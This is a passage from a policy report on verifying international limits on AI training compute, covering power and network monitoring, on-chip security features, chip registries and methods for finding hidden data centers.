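Whichever method the verifier uses, its error sets a limit on what it can detect. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips with the speed and utilization of the earlier 90-day example. If the estimate of total work over 90 days is 5% too low, the error leaves room for

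$$0.05 \times 10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^6 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is as much computing as 5,000 of the chips could do in the whole period, and enough to train a model above the EU's threshold. The calculation assumes that the error always favors the developer. Random errors in individual readings would largely cancel out over 90 days, so the danger is a persistent bias, which a developer might discover or create.

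To rule out a hidden run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in this cluster, the verifier would have to keep the error below about 3%. MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would require an error below about 0.3%. In a cluster of a million chips, a 5% error could hide a run of $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is above California's threshold. Verifiers of larger clusters therefore need better measurements or a higher limit.

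### What a power meter can establish

Baker and colleagues favor physical sensors partly because the sensors don't rely on the developer's own chips or software to take readings. But the energy a chip needs for one operation varies with the number format, the voltage, the values it is multiplying and where it stores them. A developer controls all of these. It could run its declared work efficiently, report the power use of an inefficient version, and use the difference for something else.

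Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work a power meter cannot rule out on Nvidia's A100 chips, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed. In the worst case the fraction was 1.16. It can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule the researchers built to cheat the meter hid at least 0.41. The fraction that could not be ruled out fell to 0.059 when the verifier could also repeat the declared work under observed conditions and every other restriction they considered was in place.

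For the 100,000 chips above, whose full capacity over 90 days is $7.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, even 0.059 would leave about $4.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP unexplained. This is a rough guide, since other chips may behave differently, but it is nearly three times the amount left by the 5% error, and it assumes a perfect meter. Power meters alone are too weak to enforce a limit near today's thresholds.

Sensors are better at detecting whether chips are training a model at all, which would help enforce an agreement that reserves certain data centers for inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the supply of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He gave a statistical model examples of only permitted activity (idling and answering prompts) and had it flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of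 the five-second stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When run as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Earlier studies had instead developed their detectors using examples of training. According to Kimpson, these detectors recognized undisguised training 97% or 98% of the time, but as little as 43% of the time when it was disguised in a way the examples had not included.

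These results are impressive for a sensor on a cable, but Kimpson tested only one chip running a very small model. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours for each chip, a verifier monitoring 100,000 chips separately would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. It would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once. That seems workable for a large training run, though Kimpson did not test it.

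The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to treat training as permitted work and later fail to flag it. The verifier should therefore witness the recording, spread it over several days, and periodically test that the monitor still detects known training.

A meter for a whole building would be much cheaper than one for every chip. In most large training runs, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm that needs only two power readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs and raised false alarms in 1% of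 cases.

They then tried eight disguises. One worked, hiding up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took about two to four times the compute. If that holds for large models, the meter would be valuable even when it misses hidden training, because the disguise would require so much extra compute. But the power readings were simulated, and other equipment with a regular cycle can also set off the detector.

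### Recording the traffic

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Verifiers could place taps inside a data center, where chips exchange data as they work together, or at its connections to the outside.

Inside a data center, taps closer to the chips reveal more but are harder to build. Baker and colleagues explain that individual chips exchange data at terabytes per second through proprietary connections, so tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the building. The links between servers are slower and easier to tap, but they carry only part of the traffic. A single tap on these links would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to save random samples or analyze the data on the spot.

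The verifier also needs software that can determine from a sample of traffic whether the cluster ran the declared program and nothing else, which is harder than recording the data. The software could predict the traffic from the declared program or reconstruct the program from the traffic. Baker and colleagues consider building such software an unsolved problem. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the developer would also have to provide the keys, at least inside a trusted cluster.

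Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead of analyzing it. Chips would be divided into groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry prompts and answers, which are short, but not the huge updates that chips exchange when thousands of them train one model. Inspectors would only have to check that nobody had added a cable, and would not need to see any code. The restriction works best for data centers that only run inference, and it would not stop a single group from training a small model.

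Monitoring at the data center's edge is meant to stop anyone from taking out the results of undeclared work. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that sends the verifier fingerprints of all data entering or leaving. The verifier can later pick some fingerprints at random, and the developer must show in a trusted cluster that declared work produced the matching data. Optical splitters, which passively divide a beam of light, let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so the two sides don't have to agree on a processor that both trust. The device also evens out the timing of the traffic and overwrites unused fields, because either could carry a hidden message.

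The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. As long as verifiers tolerate small numerical differences, a developer could use them to smuggle out about 0.1 bits of data per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a busy cluster of 200,000 chips could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable inference would close most of this leak, so the work on rounding differences is important.

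### The jointly verified data center

Most of these checks need somewhere to process the developer's secrets. In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues propose simple verification hardware in ordinary data centers and a "mutually verified data center" that runs the sensitive checks for both sides.

One option is to put the verification facility at a neutral site. That would prevent either rival from controlling the building, but each would have to send its most valuable files abroad and rely on the host country not to interfere. A site in the developer's own country keeps the files at home, but the verifier has to worry about tampering whenever its staff are away. Neither choice is obviously better, though governments that worry most about theft will probably prefer a site at home.

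Baker and colleagues describe how two parties could divide control of such a cluster. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers so that it can trust the results. The developer controls the space around them so it can be confident that no information leaks. Its guards search everyone who leaves, supervise what appears on the screens and cut off outside connections. The room might also need a metal lining to block radio signals. Rival states may need two such clusters, with the roles reversed in the second.

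Each side would also want to inspect the equipment for hidden functions. They could agree on simple, published designs, watch the manufacturing, scan every device and take a random sample apart, but AI chips are too complex for these checks to be fully convincing. To repeat a training run closely, the cluster may need the same type of chip as the developer used, perhaps from a manufacturer that the verifier distrusts. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitating an AI chip on other hardware costs around 10,000 times as much as using the real one, so a verifier could do this only for tiny samples. Alternatively, it can run the same work on chips from a supplier it trusts and check whether the results roughly agree.

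Only a pass or fail for each check should leave the building, and the developer would confirm that the message contained nothing else. This is easier if the developer knows in advance which tests the verifier will run, because it can then predict much of the output and block anything unexpected. But the verifier has reason to keep some tests secret. A possible compromise is to keep the tests secret but fix the length of the answer at one bit.

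Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The cluster could be small, since the earlier example needed only 1,000 chips for two days, but it would be difficult to get two hostile governments to trust the same machines.

### What existed in late 2026

| Component | Stage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of inference | Working open-source software; pilot in preparation | Tests on frontier models and against a determined state |
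| Repeating training segments | Small experiments | Reliable protection against fakes; a method for reinforcement learning |
| Current sensors on chips | Tests on single chips | Tests on whole clusters |
| Power meters for buildings | Simulation | Data from a real AI data center |
| Network taps inside data centers | Pilot in preparation | Software to interpret the traffic |
| Tap at the data center's edge | Design | A working device |
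| Cluster that rival states both trust | Design | A site, equipment that both accept, and an agreement |

The pilots were at the scale of server racks. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, described two of them in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after AI company employees called for tools to do so in July 2026. Amodo was building a system on one rack of H200 chips that combines network taps with the inference checks of Karvonen and colleagues. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The team chooses what to test and publishes its results, including the failures. These published failures will be especially useful because both companies have an interest in the field's success.

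Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their edge device in a few months. Scaling up would take much longer. Precise accounting might require a sensor or tap for every chip, and Baker and colleagues note that this would mean manufacturing and installing millions of them. One device per server rack would be far cheaper but would make it easier to hide work.

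## Security features built into AI chips

Sensors and network taps monitor a chip from the outside. If chips kept accurate records of their own work, a verifier would need fewer external devices and could get more precise results. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually verify claims with the smallest margins of error. They also see severe security problems, because the verifier has to trust a chip that the prover owns and that an untrusted supplier may have built. Some of these features are already common in commercial chips because they protect customers' data.

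### What makes a chip's report credible

A report from a chip is useful only if the chip's owner can't falsify it. Four features work together to prevent this.

Secure boot controls which system software runs on a chip. When the chip powers up, it first runs a short program that the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the silicon. This program computes a fingerprint of the next piece of software and checks that the manufacturer has signed it. If the signature is valid, that software loads and checks the next piece in the same way. Otherwise the chip doesn't start. The owner therefore can't install system software that, for example, undercounts the chip's operations. But signed software may still contain a flaw that lets the owner take control, and anyone who holds the signing key can approve any software.

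Each chip also contains a private key, a secret number that should never leave it. The chip uses the key to sign reports, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a report came from that chip and that nobody has changed it. In an exchange called attestation, the verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and a fingerprint of its system software and settings. Because the number is different each time, the owner can't reuse an old report.

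Confidential computing also keeps programs and data encrypted outside the protected hardware. Customers send the key to their data only after attestation shows that the approved software is running. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the feature did not yet support work spread over several AI chips. Nvidia has since announced racks that extend it to 72 chips at once, and the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would fill 139 of them.

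The fourth feature is a seal or enclosure that protects the private key from someone with physical access to the chip. A tamper-evident seal shows a later inspector that somebody opened the case. A more advanced enclosure detects an attempt to open it and erases the key, so the chip can no longer sign anything. Banks already protect encryption keys this way, but an enclosure for an H100 would also have to let out up to 700 watts of heat.

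### Signed records of work

Petrie and colleagues describe how chips could produce "receipts" for a training run:

1. Each chip counts the operations that went into an intermediate result, such as an update to the weights, and signs the count.
2. The receipt travels with the result to the next chip, which adds its own count.
3. At the end, the receipts lead back to the random weights with which training began, and their sum is the compute used for the model.
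4. A final receipt states only whether the sum is below the agreed limit.

In the 90-day example, each of the 10,000 chips would count about $3.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, for a total of $3.1 \times 10^{25}$. The verifier could learn that the total was below California's threshold without learning the exact figure. The verifier could also use receipts for everything the chips did, including idle time, for compute accounting. If the counters were trustworthy, they would be far more precise than a power meter.

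The receipts have weaknesses even if nobody tampers with the chips. A developer could do part of the work on undeclared chips and bring in the results disguised as training data. Petrie and colleagues think this problem is probably solvable. The developer could also disguise its code so that the system software can't identify the model it is running, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Receipts also can't show what someone does with a model's output. For example, a search for software flaws would produce the same receipt whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

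### Working out a chip's location from signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a chip is nearby. Suppose a data center in Malaysia buys AI chips, and the verifier has a trusted server, called a landmark, in Singapore. The landmark sends a random number to a chip, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this takes. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip's distance $d$ from the landmark is at most

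$$d = \frac{200 \times 10}{2} = 1{,}000 \text{ km}$$

Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler with a radio link could send signals at the full speed of light, 300 km per millisecond, but a 10-millisecond reply would still have to come from within 1,500 km.

A slow reply proves much less, because cable detours, network equipment and the signing itself all add delay, so a chip always looks farther away than it is. If a reply took 40 milliseconds, the chip might be in Shenzhen or on a congested network in Malaysia, and the owner would have to show its location in another way. Petrie and colleagues say the method typically locates a chip only to within a country. They add that a chip could deliberately delay its replies to show only that it is inside the permitted region, which would make the check more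 acceptable to owners who want to hide their exact sites.

A location check finds a chip's private key, which may not be where the chip is. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer in Malaysia that answers for a chip in China. A chip with no outside connection can't answer, and some secure facilities would want to keep theirs disconnected. For an international agreement, location checks are therefore mainly a way to keep a chip register up to date. They don't show what the chips are doing or detect unregistered chips.

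### Licenses that expire

A chip could also require permission to keep running. An authority would sign a license for a particular chip and period, and the chip would check the signature and the expiry date. If the authority refused to renew the license, the chip would stop or fall back to a few basic functions. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because an owner could block a "stop" signal. The chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back, or it could count operations instead of days.

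The length of the license determines how much computing a violator can still do after being caught. Suppose 10,000 chips have 90-day licenses with evenly spread expiry dates. They would run for another 45 days on average and could together do about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, more than the EU's threshold. With one-week licenses, they could do about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$. But shorter licenses make outages of the licensing service more disruptive. With one-week licenses, a week-long outage would stop every chip.

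### Features that inform and features that disable

Most of these features could either report a fact or act on it.

| Feature | When it only informs | When it can disable |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Reports that a chip is within some distance of a landmark | Restricts a chip that can't show it is in a permitted area |
| Signed record | Reports the compute behind a model | Blocks training beyond a limit |
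| Tamper detection | Leaves a trace or erases the signing key | Destroys the chip |
| Renewable license | Not applicable | Stops or restricts the chip on expiry |

Disabling features work even against a terrorist group that doesn't fear punishment or a state too powerful to punish. Informing features leave the response to governments, and Petrie and colleagues argue that they give states no new coercive power. A compromise is a binding commitment, in which the owner locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and other states can confirm this. Two rivals could take turns committing small batches of chips, so that neither has to commit its whole stock first.

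Whether a chip only reports its location or also restricts where it can run depends on who controls updates. If a manufacturer can force new system software onto a chip, it can quickly turn a location report into a location restriction. A state that wants only verification should insist that owners can refuse updates, even though this leaves some security flaws unrepaired.

### What is on sale and what the law requires

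Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its AI chips since the H100. Its main product for tracking chips is Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, customers use Fleet Intelligence to monitor chips across their data centers, and it could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

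On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" based outside the United States, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use the tool. It lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export control agency. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted. It relies on the customer's cooperation, so it is better at helping an honest company prove compliance than at catching a smuggler.

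Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security reasons, according to two people with knowledge of its operations cited by Reuters. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, says that working prototypes exist on H100s. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) also mentions demonstrations of the delay method on these chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed the remark.

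Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). By 9 December, the House's final version of the defense bill included the Act. It was not yet law, but The Business Times expected Congress to pass the defense bill within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

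Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version of the Act that may differ from the final one, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism would not have to be in the chip, since the department could accept periodic inspections or a trusted company's statement that all its chips are accounted for. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a feature that stops chips from working outside a permitted area, or a location check that needs new hardware, though it does not forbid any of them.

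Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that an earlier version of the bill set a deadline of 180 days instead of a year, and that better mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. Rehman also objects that the department is allowed but not required to keep a register of exported chips, although such a register could later help verify a treaty. The June wording exempts chips inside the United States. This is the most important limitation for an international agreement, because China would hardly accept a system that tracked chips everywhere except in the country with the most frontier developers.

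### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues propose a more complete system, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), in a study commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. They would put each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler chip, the guarantee processor. All data going in or out would pass through this processor, which could encrypt it, sign records of it and, if the parties wanted, block work that broke a rule. The processor's design would be public, and states could update the rules as AI changed without replacing the hardware.

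Trust would then rest mainly on the small processor and the enclosure. This is the proposal's main attraction, because experts can examine a simple processor much more thoroughly than an AI chip. The rules could cover more than compute. For example, they could require that a powerful model's weights leave an enclosure only in encrypted form, and that only another approved enclosure be able to decrypt them.

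Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete flexHEG as of late 2026. Some parts exist, including open-source security processors, confidential computing and prototypes of tests that hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect high physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years to develop. An early version could use a server's network card as the guarantee processor, with locks, seals and cameras instead of a tamper-proof enclosure. This would be good enough for trials between friendly states, but probably not for rivals.

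### Trusting an adversary's chips

The United States designs most of the leading AI chips, and China has reason to suspect that they contain undisclosed features. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors or kill switches. A year later, Beijing called planned US chip legislation a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Under international monitoring, the United States would have similar suspicions about Chinese-designed chips, since it would have to rely on their records.

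Petrie and colleagues reply that both sides could review a published design, watch production and take random samples apart. If 1% of the chips contained a hidden change, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, dismantling that many would cost around $9 million, which is affordable. Recognizing the change is harder. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its published design as an unsolved problem. Open designs therefore answer the objection fairly well for a guarantee processor but much less well for the AI chip beside it. An enclosure could limit the damage by blocking secret messages to and from the AI chip, but it could not rule out a built-in fault that appears on a set date.

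### Attacks by the owner

A state that owns a chip can study it in a laboratory for months. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they intercepted data on its way to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's confidential computing systems. They could then forge the proof that work on an Nvidia AI chip was protected. Chip makers generally don't promise that their products will withstand physical attacks like this one.

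If breaking each chip cost $1,000, a state could forge the records of 10,000 chips for $10 million, about 3% of what the chips cost. An effective defense must make the attack much more expensive or much easier to detect. Enclosures could do both. If a state had opened a tenth of its enclosures, and opening them left a trace, an inspector who examined 50 at random would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that had been opened. Chip features are a poor substitute for inspections but could make short inspections much more informative.

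### Who controls the switch

A government or company that could stop the world's AI chips, or a hacker who stole the licensing key, would have enormous power over other countries' economies and armed forces. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute could be abused and suggest requiring the approval of several states. Baker and colleagues likewise recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action.

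How well joint control of chips works depends on what the states must approve. If every license needs signatures from both the United States and China, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, a violator can license itself. If any two of five states can approve a license, at least four would have to refuse before a chip stopped, although two allies could keep each other's chips running despite violations. For new restrictions, it makes sense to require every state's consent.

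Chips could also always allow some uses without a license, such as running in small clusters, so that hospitals and ordinary businesses would not depend on one. Even with these protections, rival powers seem unlikely to give foreigners even partial power to restrict their military computers. They are much more likely to accept features that only provide information.

### Replacing the installed chips

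Many chips in use lack some or all of these features. A software update can add some of them, such as location checks on H100s, within months. For features that software can't add, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both retrofits and new designs. A retrofitted enclosure could hold a standard eight-chip server, so the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would need about 2.5 million enclosures. Replacing all those chips at once would cost roughly $630 billion at the 2025 H100 price.

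Waiting for owners to replace older chips that lack the security features would be cheaper but slow. Suppose it takes two years to develop a secure chip and start mass production, every new chip after that has the features, and the number of AI chips in the world doubles every year. There would be about 81 million older chips when production started, and three years later they would make up an eighth of the total. Companies commonly write off servers over five or six years, so most of the older chips would be gone about eight years after the decision to develop secure ones. If growth were slower, the older chips would remain a larger share for longer.

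Even as an eighth of the total, the same 81 million chips would be enough for 8,000 clusters of 10,000. An agreement that began before they wore out would need to put them in enclosures, monitor them from outside or have their owners destroy them.

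## Finding undeclared data centers and chips

Inspectors can attach monitors and enclosures only to chips they know about. To find the others, a verifier can trace every chip from the factory or look for buildings that resemble data centers. Scher and Thiergart recommend relying mainly on tracing chips. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make the world's AI chips, while a great many buildings could house a hidden cluster. Most known data centers are also irrelevant, since more than 80% of the electricity they use goes to work other than AI.

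### Following chips from factory to owner

A registry would record each chip's serial number at the factory, and then every sale, move and scrapping. The verifier would balance the books at intervals, much as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. For one country over one year, the number of missing chips is

$$U = S_0 + P + I - E - D - S_1$$

Here $S_0$ is the stock at the start of the year, $P$ production, $I$ imports, $E$ exports, $D$ certified destruction and $S_1$ the stock that inspectors count at the end. Suppose a country starts with 1,000,000 chips, makes or imports 400,000, exports 100,000 and destroys 20,000. It should have 1,280,000. If inspectors count 1,270,000, 10,000 are missing, enough for the 90-day run of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in the earlier example. An error of less than 1% in the count could therefore hide a serious violation. Serial numbers help because inspectors can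 trace each missing chip to its last recorded owner, who has to explain where it went.

The result also depends on an honest production figure. A verifier can check this figure against suppliers' deliveries of parts such as high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and only three companies make. An H100 uses five stacks of this memory, so if the memory makers sold 50,000 more stacks than the declared chips required, up to 10,000 H100s could be undeclared. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for frontier chips infeasible for now because of their size and complexity.

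A chip factory that reports honestly can still be wrong about who receives its chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that Huawei had used other companies to obtain more than 2 million processor dies made by TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei. To catch such cases, a verifier would have to compare the registry with customs and bank records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for regions that import far more AI chips than their declared data centers need. It cites Blue Lantern, an American program in which officials check buyers of military equipment before and after delivery.

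### Chips that no registry recorded

A registry opened today would have to start with millions of chips already in use. Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of them to an owner but has matched only 15% to specific buildings. It looked only for large, visible sites, so governments with access to sales records should do much better. *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together locate 98.5% of existing chips. They would find most in giant data centers and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

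The missing 1.5% would still matter, because it is about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips. If one group had them all, it could do more than $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days, nearly twice the compute that went into Grok 4. But many of these chips would probably belong to small owners with nothing to hide. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments start tracking resales now and offer small owners tax breaks to move their chips into large data centers, where they are easier to count.

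Smuggled chips are harder to estimate because the people who know the numbers conceal them. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If one buyer had all the chips, the low end would be enough for one training run above the EU's threshold, and the median would be enough for one well above California's. The range is too wide to give a verifier a useful upper limit on hidden computing.

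Foreign sales records don't cover Chinese-made chips. Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Production has probably grown since. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 60% of the speed of an H100, according to specifications in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). If 5% of 200,000 such chips went unreported, those 10,000 chips could do about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 90 days. Outsiders cannot estimate Chinese production to within 5%, so an agreement would need to provide access to Chinese factories and their suppliers. China would likewise want access to the factories that supply American companies.

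### The power draw of a hidden cluster

A violator who obtains chips secretly still has to power and cool them. A cluster that can pass $10^{25}$ FLOP in 90 days needs about 3,200 H100s at the usual 40% utilization. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes that servers draw 80% of their rated power and that cooling adds 60% to that draw. Each H100 would then account for about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and the cluster would draw about 5 megawatts. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity.

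| Hardware | Chips needed | Average draw for $10^{25}$ FLOP in 90 days | Average draw for $10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, air-cooled | 3,200 | 5.2 MW | 52 MW |
| B200, air-cooled | 1,400 | 3.3 MW | 33 MW |
| GB200, liquid-cooled | 1,400 | 2.7 MW | 27 MW |

(The chip numbers are for the smaller run. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve all of these figures.)

American industry uses about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year through roughly 1 million meters, so the average industrial customer draws a little over 0.1 MW. The H100 cluster would draw about 45 times as much, but it would add only 3.5% to the load of a 150 MW steel mill or refinery. Parshall counts about fifty American industrial sites that large. A verifier with the utility's records would therefore notice the cluster if it had its own meter, but perhaps not if it shared one with heavy industry.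 A violator could also cut the H100 cluster's draw to about 1.3 MW by spreading the same training run over a year.

### Satellite images and heat

Although a foreign verifier usually has no access to a utility's records, it can use satellites without anyone's permission. Commercial satellites can distinguish objects less than a meter across, enough to show construction work, transformers and cooling equipment. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as an independent check because building permits and company statements are insufficient on their own. The study draws on Epoch AI's public database of frontier data centers. Epoch finds candidate sites in public sources, then confirms the details with permits, company documents and images.

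Cooling equipment is the best clue to an undeclared data center. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

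The estimated limit of reliable detection from satellite images is about 10 MW. An image classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above that size in its sample, and the four it missed were all smaller. Four misses are thin evidence for a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may well do better than a public classifier. Still, every cluster in the $10^{25}$ FLOP column of the table is below 10 MW, and every one in the $10^{26}$ column is far above it. A verifier that relied on satellites could probably enforce California's threshold, but not the EU's, against an operator that didn't try to hide.

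Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state made a serious effort to conceal them. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because computing produces so much heat, but they note that a state could build underground or release the heat into a large body of water. Construction may be easier to detect than operation in such cases. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* finds that heat from a seabed site would rarely show at the surface, while the shipyards and cable-laying ships needed to build it would be quite visible. According to the study, a state would be more likely to use a disguised or underground site on land.

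### Electricity records

With a utility's cooperation, a verifier can find much smaller sites, because AI clusters that train around the clock use electricity at a nearly constant rate, while most businesses use much less at night. Parshall measures this difference with the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while such a cluster stays close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that drew more than 50 kilowatts on average, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9, so inspectors could visit all such buildings.

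Using this method, Parshall finds that even a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft would leave unregistered, would almost always stand out if it had its own meter. It would draw about 26 kilowatts, about what 20 American households use.

A utility can detect that someone is bypassing a meter by comparing the electricity that enters a neighborhood with the total that its customers' meters record. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used this method against cannabis growers, who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that there were some 4,000 illegal sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip cluster. BC Hydro reduced the theft by more than 80%. That is encouraging, but the remaining theft would still represent hundreds of sites, and the utility had a strong incentive to find them. A state hiding its own project can order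 its utilities to falsify their records. It can also generate power off the grid, which Parshall's analysis does not cover.

### How long a project could stay hidden

No study appears to estimate how long a covert training project would go undetected. Parshall comes closest, by calculating how many surprise visits inspectors would need if a violator hid small clusters behind the electricity meters of larger businesses. Parshall assumes that each business must use at least five times as much electricity as the cluster, since a larger addition would attract attention. On that assumption, about 235,000 American sites could each hide 16 chips.

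In one scenario, a violator trains a model with $10^{26}$ FLOP over two years and needs 131 such hiding places. If inspectors visit 2,649 of the 235,000 candidates a year, chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within the two years. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The probability that the project is still undetected after $t$ years is roughly

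$$e^{-131 \times 2649 \times t / 235000} \approx e^{-1.5t}$$

The project would have about an even chance of lasting six months, by which time it would have done a quarter of its training. It would have a 22% chance of lasting a year and a 5% chance of finishing. A project aiming for $10^{25}$ FLOP would need only 13 hiding places and would have a 75% chance of finishing at the same rate of inspection. Inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have a 95% chance of catching it.

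At today's pace of progress, Rahman calculates, a training run that takes more than about four and a half months is not worth starting, because a later run with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. The two-year limit therefore applies only if a treaty has slowed progress. Training faster would do little to help a violator avoid detection, because finishing five times sooner requires about five times as many clusters, so the chance that inspectors find one before the run ends stays roughly the same.

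These estimates assume that every visit to a hiding place uncovers the cluster and that the violator can't influence where inspectors go. Both assumptions are more plausible for a private group in a cooperative country than for a government. If small clusters could also hide behind much larger businesses without attracting attention, Parshall's estimate would rise to about 6,700 visits a year for the $10^{26}$ FLOP run and about 40,000 for the smaller run.

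### Training spread over many small sites

All of this assumes that many small clusters can train one large model together. The DiLoCo family of methods, which is newer, needs much less communication between chips than ordinary training. Each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it separately on its own share of the data for a number of steps. The sites then compress their changes to the weights, exchange and average them, and start again from the result.

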